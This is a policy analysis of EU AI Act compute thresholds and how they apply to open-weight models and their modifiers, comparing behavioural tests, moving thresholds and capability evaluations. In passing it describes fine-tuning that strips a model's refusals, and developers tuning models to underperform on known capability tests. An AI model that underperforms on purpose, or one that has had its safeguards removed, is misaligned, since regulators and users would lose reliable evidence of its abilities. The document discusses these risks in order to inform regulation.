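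The European Commission prefers compute as a criterion, although it is imperfect, because many people need to find out whether they are providers, and compute is a single number they can estimate fairly easily. The Commission expects a modification that uses a third of the original compute to involve a lot of new data and change the model significantly. It also set the criterion relative to the original model's compute to avoid discouraging people from modifying small models, for which the same amount of new text takes less computation.

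These are good reasons to treat heavy modifiers as providers, but they give much less support to the assumption that light modifications do not matter. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently meet the criterion, which it calls "primarily forward-looking", and says it may change its approach.

Hacker and Holweg would keep the one-third criterion and add a short assessment of likely consequences. A modifier who stayed below one third would still become a provider if the assessment revealed a major risk. Fine-tuning on well-chosen industrial data would normally pass, while fine-tuning on hate speech would not. The Article 55 duties would apply only if the modification changed the systemic risk. This proposal covers risky modifications that fall below the compute threshold, but small companies would have to decide for themselves what counts as a major risk, and careless ones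 would probably conclude that their modifications posed none.

### Measuring the change in behaviour

Another approach is to compare the original and modified models directly. The Act already applies a concept of "substantial modification" to high-risk AI systems, which depends partly on whether a change alters the system's intended purpose. This test does not transfer well to general-purpose models, whose intended purpose is harder to discern, as CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) notes.

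Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, propose measuring behaviour instead. Testers would estimate the original model's level in each of four broad cognitive domains, do the same for the modified model, and add up the absolute differences:

d = |C₁ − C₁′| + |C₂ − C₂′| + |C₃ − C₃′| + |C₄ − C₄′|

If the original scored 3, 4, 2 and 5 and the modified model scored 4, 4, 3 and 4, the distance would be 1 + 0 + 1 + 1 = 3. The modified model would count as new, or meet one condition for being new, if the distance exceeded a threshold, which the study leaves to policymakers.

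Pacchiardi and colleagues chose this measure partly because it handles successive changes well. If two modifiers push each ability in the same direction, the distances between successive versions add up to the distance between the first model and the last. A regulator that compared every version with the first release could therefore detect a large change made in small steps, but the last modifier might then become a provider mainly because of what others had done. Comparing each version only with its predecessor would be fairer to that modifier but would miss the accumulated change.

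Their other direct measure compares answers to individual multiple-choice questions. It uses the probability that each model gives to every option and corrects for the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

With observed agreement of 0.85 and expected agreement of 0.70, κ is 0.5. A value of 1 means the models always choose the same option with certainty, and 0 means they agree no more than two independent models of the same accuracy would. A modified model would count as new if κ fell below a set level. This test can detect narrow changes that leave the broad capability profile intact, but the result depends heavily on which questions are asked. Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer the capability profile because general-purpose models are defined by the breadth of what they can do.

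That preference is a weakness when the modification removes safeguards. A model trained to stop refusing dangerous requests may have the same abilities as before. Snowdon, another version of Qwen3.5-397B, illustrates the problem. Thomson Reuters's joint laboratory with Imperial College London made it to change the model's values. In the results from Chen and colleagues, its overall average rose only from 73.0% to 73.6%, while its political neutrality score rose from 51.5% to 85.3% and its score under adversarial testing fell from 95.9% to 78.8%. A measure of broad ability would probably have missed most of these changes. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest adding a profile of the model's propensities, meaning what it tends to do, but leave that for later work. For open weights, a propensity profile seems more urgent than the capability profile.

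The study also considers proxies for behaviour change that are easier to measure, such as cost, compute, and the amount and variety of data. To test a proxy, researchers would modify several models by one method at different strengths and measure how much their behaviour changed. They would set a limit only if the proxy predicted the change well, and they would have to repeat the test for each common method. Compute does not work as a proxy for quantisation, which stores the weights less precisely without retraining them. A limit set at a single fraction of the original compute would therefore miss quantisation. It would also treat removing skills or knowledge the same as adding them, although removing them is much easier.

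Pacchiardi and colleagues expect direct testing to be "moderately burdensome" unless somebody establishes good proxies, but they don't estimate how much money or time it would take. Open weights reduce the burden because the modifier has both versions of the model and can read the answer probabilities directly. Some of the capability tests could also be used to decide whether the model is general-purpose. But modifiers can calculate compute before they start training, while they can measure the change in behaviour only afterwards. A hobbyist might therefore discover after a weekend of fine-tuning that they had taken on the duties of a model provider.

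The Joint Research Centre commissioned the study, one of six by outside experts, and says this work informed the Commission's guidelines. The Commission still chose compute as the measure for modifications, though it may later use benchmarks to decide which models are general-purpose.

### What the first developer can assess

Even a good behavioural test would miss many of the people who remove safeguards. The Act covers models supplied in the course of a commercial activity, which may exclude a hobbyist who uploads a modified copy. An attacker who uses a modified copy privately does not place it on the market at all. The original developer is easier to identify and can act before anyone else has the weights, which is the practical argument for making it assess foreseeable modifications before release.

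The Commission holds those who heavily modify systemic-risk models responsible partly because the original provider "cannot reasonably foresee" how such large modifications will change the risk. That suggests the original provider should consider smaller modifications, particularly when those making them have no duty to do so. The Code of Practice already calls for signatories' safeguards to withstand fine-tuning attacks.

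A developer can run useful tests of how fine-tuning might change its model, even though nobody can predict the effects exactly. Pacchiardi and colleagues know of no technique that can guarantee how far a given amount of fine-tuning will change a model's behaviour, and doubt that one will appear soon. But the developer knows that some users will remove the refusals and that others will train the model on specialised material, so it can try both on its own copy and see what the model then does. It cannot test every combination, and a method invented a year later may give a worse result. Hacker and Holweg would therefore have the original developer test the base model and each modifier test its own version for the intended use. They would generally not hold the original developer responsible for risks that arise only from how somebody else applies the model.

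Under current EU law, the developer of an open model trained with 4 × 10^24 FLOP has no obligation under Article 55 to assess what happens when people remove its safeguards. A modifier who removes them with a few minutes' computation falls far below the threshold of one third of the original training compute. Neither has to make the assessment unless the Commission designates the model or finds that the modification itself was significant.

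## Whether to keep, raise, supplement or replace the thresholds

The developer of an open model trained with 4 × 10^24 FLOP has no Article 55 duties because EU law uses training compute to decide who must look for systemic risks. Heim and Koessler defend this use of compute. They want the threshold to ensure that regulators know about potentially dangerous models and that companies spend enough on understanding them. A regulator could also require some precautions at the threshold, as long as it lifts them if they prove unnecessary.

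### Compute as a first filter for open models

Supporters of compute thresholds argue that training compute correlates with capability, that developers know how much they used before release, that outsiders can check the figure, and that a compute threshold spares small developers. They make these claims about all general-purpose models, and some of the claims are stronger than others for open-weight models.

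Compute tracks capability best among models trained at about the same time with similar methods. Heim and Koessler acknowledge that training becomes more efficient, but describe this as gradual progress rather than a way of evading the threshold. But open models have sometimes become more efficient quickly. Qwen2.5-72B matched Llama 3.1 405B within two months, using a fifth of the compute. Erben and colleagues find that the link between compute and capability has weakened as developers do more of their work after pre-training. Total compute still gives some indication of a model's average performance across many tasks, but it does not reliably predict performance on any single one. This is a serious limitation for open releases, because the worry is often a single ability, such as finding exploitable flaws in software.

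The compute figure is much more useful if the regulator learns it early. If a developer notifies the regulator before a training run of two to six months, both can use that time to prepare tests. The notification contains little about risk because the model does not exist yet, so Erben and colleagues want the developer to report again when training ends and once more when the model is final. For an open model, the report at the end of training would probably be the most valuable, because the developer can then test the model but has not yet published it.

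Outsiders can check a compute figure in principle, but governments have not built the means to do so. Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the EU Act and the 2023 US order both relied on figures that developers reported themselves. Cloud companies already keep records that would allow a rough check, but each company's records cover only its own machines. Software that recognises AI training from signs such as power use and network traffic has reached 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model, but nobody has systematically tested it against a developer who disguises the work. Chips that securely count their own operations would take 18 months to four years to develop and about four more years to become widespread. Outsiders can confirm a model's size from its published weights, but not how much text the developer trained it on.

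Computation gets cheaper each year, so more small developers can afford training runs that cross the threshold. Heim and Koessler count this as a reason to raise it. But the threshold has also exempted open models from some very large companies, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Microsoft's Phi-4, because it depends on the size of the training run rather than the size of the company.

### The objections of Hooker and Cohere

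Sara Hooker made the best-known case against compute thresholds in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), when she headed Cohere For AI, the research arm of Cohere. She doubts that training compute is a good proxy for risk and warns that thresholds may quickly become obsolete. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) adapts her argument for policymakers. Cohere develops language models, including open-weight ones, so it would have to comply with any duties a threshold placed on its models. That is a reason to check its evidence carefully, though some of the evidence is good.

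Cohere contrasts compute with thresholds in other fields, such as low birth weight in infants or the risk of an aircraft hitting an obstacle near an airport, where the measure has a clear and well-established relationship to the harm. With AI, a regulator has to infer capability from compute and then risk from capability, and both inferences are imprecise.

Cohere's examples of small models beating large ones are less convincing. They include Meta's Llama 3-8B outperforming Falcon 180B, and Cohere's own Aya 23 8B outperforming BLOOM 176B. The sizes in these names are parameter counts, but training compute also depends on the amount of training data. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens takes 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, as much as training a 180-billion-parameter model on 670 billion tokens, so a small model can beat a large one without having used less compute. Epoch's later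 comparisons use estimates of training compute and support Cohere's conclusion much better.

Cohere also wrote in July 2024 that existing models were unlikely to meet the thresholds. By Epoch's estimates, this was wrong for the EU threshold, which GPT-4 had passed in 2023. That same month, Meta published Llama 3.1 405B, whose training compute was nearly four times the EU threshold.

Cohere's warning about gaming is more serious. A developer can stop training just below 10^25 FLOP, and if it publishes the weights, others can continue training from there. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a mid-2025 industry submission in the German parliament's lobby register, argues that if small modifications count toward the threshold, someone with a model just below it might skip a safety update to avoid crossing it.

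Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker misunderstands the threshold's purpose and describes the existing rules inaccurately. They argue that the threshold is a filter that only starts the scrutiny, so it can be crude. This is a good answer when the threshold captures a harmless model, because the provider loses some time and money but tests the model, finds little to worry about and can contest the classification.

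Erben and colleagues argue that the threshold need not be perfect, because the European Commission can still designate a model that falls below it. This argument is weaker for the open release of a dangerous model, because the Commission would have to act before publication to affect the release, and nobody would have had to tell it about the model.

So the reply holds for open models only if something else identifies the models that the threshold misses before they are released. Heim and Koessler suggest supplementing compute with capability evaluations, to catch the most capable models, or with the number of users, to catch the most popular. The number of users cannot help here, since a model has no users before its release. Capability evaluations could help if the law required developers to run them on models below the threshold.

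### Four rules applied to three open models

Llama 3.1 405B is old and was trained with a lot of compute. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 is newer and much more capable but used less than a sixth as much, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's training compute is very close to the EU threshold. The table uses Epoch's compute estimates and its capability index, the ECI. The ECI is a research tool, not a legal test, so the last two rows only illustrate how a capability rule might work.

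| Rule | Llama 3.1 405B (3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, ECI 129) | Kimi K2.5 (5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, ECI 148) | DeepSeek-V4-Pro (9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, no ECI score) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep 10^25 | Above | Below | Below by 3%, within the margin of error |
| Raise to 10^26 | Below | Below | Below |
| One tenth of the largest known run | On the line or below | Below | Below |
| Capability test set at GPT-4's score, 126 | Above | Above | Almost certainly above |
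| Capability test set at GPT-5's score, 150 | Below | Below | Unknown |

### Keeping 10^25

The current threshold has the advantage of being well known. Developers can plan training runs around it, and the Commission has already based its guidelines on it. If it were kept, it would also cover a successor to DeepSeek-V4-Pro trained with about 3 × 10^25 FLOP, and Llama 3.1 would remain covered until Meta contested its classification.

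The usual objection is that a fixed threshold brings in too many models for the Commission to examine. Erben and colleagues projected how many would exceed 10^25 FLOP between August 2025 and August 2026, and their estimates ranged from 25 to 2,007. That range is too wide to plan around, but the Commission's resources are certainly small. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff in July 2026. If developers released two new models a month above the threshold, as in 2024, the unit could spend at most one and a half person-years on each, which would leave no time for older models or other work.

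This objection is weaker than it appears, because providers do most of the work. The Commission does not have to repeat every provider's evaluation, and it can choose which models to examine closely. In *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026), Chloé Touzet of SaferAI similarly recommended that regulators concentrate on the few providers of the most capable models. A low threshold lets the Commission choose from a full list of notified models, including some it might never learn about under a high threshold.

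Contested classifications still take up staff time, and providers of middling models have to pay for compliance even if the Commission never looks at their work.

### Raising the threshold to 10^26

Erben and colleagues recommend raising the threshold to 10^26 because they think the current one covers models from earlier generations that probably pose no systemic risk. *Key concerns* also asked for 10^26, ideally before the duties began in August 2025. A threshold of 10^26 would be as easy to apply as the current one and would match the number in the California, New York and Illinois laws, though a developer might still have to count its compute differently in each place. The Commission could focus on the largest hosted models, and Meta would no longer need to contest the classification of Llama 3.1.

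Raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP would, for now, remove the presumption of systemic risk for all open models, because none is known to have used that much training compute. The presumption would not cover the successor to DeepSeek-V4-Pro either. Developers with qualifying licences would regain the open-source exemption from documentation duties, which would apply up to ten times the training compute it does today. The fallback figure for people who modify a systemic-risk model, now a third of 10^25 FLOP, would presumably rise as well.

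A higher threshold would therefore exclude old open models without bringing in new ones. Supporters can answer that the Commission could still designate any model that worried it. Erben and colleagues prefer such designations for dealing with abilities that spread to smaller models. They would lower the threshold only as a last resort, because doing so would bring in many obsolete models along with the strong new ones.

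Erben and colleagues mention a possible remedy, which is to add a condition about when the developer made the model. For example, a rule that covered only models released after 2025 and trained with more than 3 × 10^24 FLOP would exclude Llama 3.1 and include Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. It would classify these three models better than any single compute threshold in the table. But Erben and colleagues object that date conditions would complicate the law considerably and might still miss some of the most capable models. The date would also need regular revision, since the models of 2026 will eventually be obsolete too.

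### Following the frontier

A threshold could instead move with the most advanced models. Erben and colleagues describe one version set at a tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run. They also recommend targeting the 10 to 20 most advanced models, though elsewhere in the study they describe the target as the most "computationally intensive" ones. A list based on capability and a list based on compute would largely agree for hosted models, but not for open ones. Kimi K2.5 scored only two points below GPT-5, so it might have made the capability list in January 2026, but it would not have made the compute list.

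A moving threshold keeps the number of covered models manageable and drops old ones without anyone having to contest their classification. It also fits the Act's relative definition of high-impact capabilities. Erben and colleagues add that society adapts to new abilities. A model that was dangerous last year may do less harm this year if companies have used better models to fix their software.

But a developer starting a training run could not be sure what the threshold would be when the run finished. The leading companies could also influence the threshold by disclosing their largest runs or keeping them secret. If the largest known run were GPT-4.5's, which Epoch estimates at 3.8 × 10^26 FLOP, the threshold would be 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, equal to the training compute of Llama 3.1 405B. If a company then announced a slightly larger run, Meta's model would drop out of the class.

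To reduce this uncertainty, Erben and colleagues propose that the regulator review the threshold twice a year and publish the range it expects to use next. The compute used in the largest training runs grows four- to fivefold a year, so each new threshold would have to allow for it to double before the next review. In a later chapter, they lean toward continuous assessment by a permanent expert body, which could react faster but would give developers less notice.

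Each year, open models would fall further behind a threshold tied to frontier training compute. If the threshold stood at 10^26 in mid-2025 and grew four- to fivefold a year, it would have reached 4 × 10^26 to 5 × 10^26 by mid-2026, about 40 to 50 times the compute used to train DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The training compute of DeepSeek's largest models has grown only about 2.2-fold a year. Such a threshold would therefore continue to cover new hosted models, but hardly any new open ones.

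Whether this is a defect depends on the regulator's aim, which Erben and colleagues leave to policymakers to decide. A regulator may want to examine the first models to reach a new level, so that it learns what is coming, or it may want to cover every model that reaches that level. A moving threshold works well for the first aim, but covering every model matters more when the models are open, because nobody can recall them.

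### Testing what the model can do

Capability tests address the main weakness of compute thresholds. A test can reveal an ability whether the developer got it from a huge training run, an efficient design or another model's answers. Depending on where the regulator sets the pass mark, a test could cover Kimi K2.5 but not Llama 3.1, which no compute threshold in the table does.

The choice of pass mark greatly affects which models are covered. GPT-4 was at the frontier when legislators were negotiating the Act, but a pass mark at its score would now include even Llama 3.1. A pass mark at GPT-5's score would exclude Kimi K2.5 and include Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot released three months later and which scores 152. Since these scores have margins of error of several points, a regulator could not confidently place either model above or below the mark. A test for a specific danger, such as breaking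 into a simulated company network, would be easier to justify than a general score. But the regulator would need a separate test for each known danger, and would miss dangers it had not thought of.

Legal certainty is the strongest argument against relying on capability evaluations alone. *Key concerns* calls them the best measure but says that developers cannot yet depend on them. Many models already score near the maximum on existing benchmarks, new benchmarks keep replacing old ones, and there is no standard way to run them. A developer would also have to train its model before it knew whether the law applied. It could tune the model to do badly on a known test, or not try hard to bring out the model's abilities.

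Heim and Koessler want a first filter that regulators can apply early, which rules out capability evaluations for now because their results come too late. This delay matters less for decisions about open release, because the harm they worry about begins with publication, and the developer can keep a finished model on its servers while somebody tests it. Late results are a much bigger problem if the regulator wants to influence the training run.

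*Key concerns* proposes capability tests as an optional alternative to compute. If providers may choose which test applies, old, weak models would leave the class, but strong models trained with little compute would still not enter it. Meta could choose the capability test for Llama 3.1 and avoid classification because the model is weak. Kimi K2.5 would also stay outside the class if Moonshot chose the compute test, because its training run was small.

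The submission also proposes a lenient rule for models derived from one that has already been through the Code's safety process. A derived model would qualify if it did no better than the original in a majority of relevant categories of ability. The submission suggests six categories, including spatial understanding, long texts, autonomous planning and advanced software engineering. An open model fine-tuned to be slightly worse in four of the six and much better at autonomous planning and software engineering would pass, although those are the two abilities an attacker would most want for breaking into computers.

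A law could use both measures in sequence. Every developer that used more than 10^24 FLOP would have to run a short set of standard tests before release, and only models with worrying results would go on to the full Article 55 duties. The tests would cover all three models in the table and every other model with a compute estimate in Epoch's figures above except Phi-4. Developers could still know in advance whether they had to test. But the cost would fall on many more companies, since 10^24 FLOP costs only about $700,000 at the price Heim and Koessler assumed. The rule would be reasonable only if the tests were cheap and the regulator supplied them.

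Regulators could also use effective compute, which adjusts training compute for progress in training methods. By Epoch's estimates, Alibaba's Qwen2-72B matched GPT-4's score with a seventh of the compute, so its 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP would count as about 2.1 × 10^25 in GPT-4's terms, which is above the EU threshold. Heim and Koessler consider effective compute a better proxy for risk than plain compute but much harder to measure. To measure it properly, researchers would have to train large models with and without each new technique, which Erben and colleagues call prohibitively expensive at the frontier. They ask whether the authorities could pay for some targeted experiments. Without such experiments, every developer would have an incentive to claim that its methods were ordinary.

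### The revision debate in the EU

The European Commission can change the compute figure without new legislation. Article 51(3) requires it to amend the thresholds by delegated act when necessary to keep them in line with the state of the art. A delegated act is a rule that the Commission adopts under powers in an existing law. It would take effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states, objected within three months, or six if the period were extended. The Commission may also add benchmarks and indicators by delegated act, so it could introduce capability tests alongside compute. Abolishing the compute presumption would probably require the Parliament and the Council to amend the law.

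The duty to update the threshold gives little guidance on whether to raise or lower it. The article mentions algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as reasons for a change. Algorithmic improvements let developers achieve a given ability with less compute, which is a reason to lower the threshold. Better hardware lets more companies cross the existing threshold, which is a reason to raise it if the aim is to cover only the most advanced models. Ansari notes that the Act contains no formula for automatic adjustment, and the words "when necessary" leave the timing largely to the Commission.

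Political pressure has been to raise the EU threshold. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies. A threshold of 10^26, for example, would probably exclude Mistral Large 2, made by the French company Mistral. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who helped write the Code of Practice, also supported revising the threshold, together with a mechanism for rebutting the classification. The Commission planned to brief the member states on 18 September 2025 and preferred to keep the matter separate from its wider effort to simplify digital law.

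In February 2026 the Commission still had a review of the compute threshold among its priorities for the year but had moved work on systemic-risk criteria down the list, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), which summarises an internal note. This combination is awkward for open models because, if the Commission raised the threshold, it would rely more on designation to cover strong models below it, and developers would have more need to know how it applied the criteria.

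Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission had not committed to updating the threshold by April, although experts and governments had asked it to and developers were expected to take tens of models past the threshold in the coming months. The summer's amendments left the Act's core requirements unchanged, according to National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*. As of December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have adopted a delegated act on the threshold or opened a public consultation on one, so the figure remains 10^25.

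### A lower or higher threshold for open models

All the proposals so far apply the same rule to open and hosted models. One could argue for a lower threshold for open models because their providers can do so little after release, but none of the governments and experts named in the revision debate appears to have proposed this. EU law comes closest by treating the manner of release as relevant to risk. Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* lists the release strategy and the possibility of removing safeguards among the factors that influence systemic risk, but neither changes the 10^25 threshold. The 2023 US order set a precedent for a lower threshold where the danger seems greater, using 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

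The argument can be put as a simple calculation. Let p be the probability that a model has a dangerous ability that a check before release would reveal, H the harm this would cause if nobody intervened, and r the share of that harm that the provider could still prevent after release. If the check leads the provider to prevent the harm, and costs c, it is worth doing when

p × H × (1 − r) > c

Suppose, for illustration, that the provider of a hosted model could still prevent 80% of the harm, and the publisher of an open model only 10%. The factor (1 − r) is then 0.2 for the hosted model and 0.9 for the open one. With the same H and c, the open model would be worth checking at a probability of danger 4.5 times lower than the hosted model.

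This is a good reason to examine open models more readily, but it does not show where the compute threshold should be. If the probability of danger were proportional to compute, the threshold for open models would be about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP, and Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro would both be above it, but there is no evidence that the probability is proportional. The calculation also leaves out the benefits of publishing weights, some of which would be lost if the duties led a developer to withhold its model's weights and offer only hosted access.

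A lower threshold for open-weight models would also be awkward to administer, because a developer may not have decided how to release its model when training starts, or may offer it as a service first and publish the weights a year later. The extra duty would have to begin when the developer decides to publish, and the law would need to require developers to give some notice before publishing.

The opposite option is a higher threshold for open models, on the grounds that outsiders can inspect them and that they spread the benefits of AI more widely. No government or expert in the revision debate seems to have proposed this either. France and Germany want relief for their companies whether or not those companies release their models openly. The nearest precedent is the US export rule of January 2025, which did not control published weights. That exemption reflected how export controls work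 and does not imply that published models are safer.

The benefits of openness are a better reason to keep the duties light, or for governments to help pay for the tests, than to skip the tests. Raising the threshold to 10^26 only for open models would also exempt the next generation of them, just as their developers seem likely to cross 10^25. If one of those models turned out to be dangerous, its developer would have had no duty under Article 55 to find out before publishing it.
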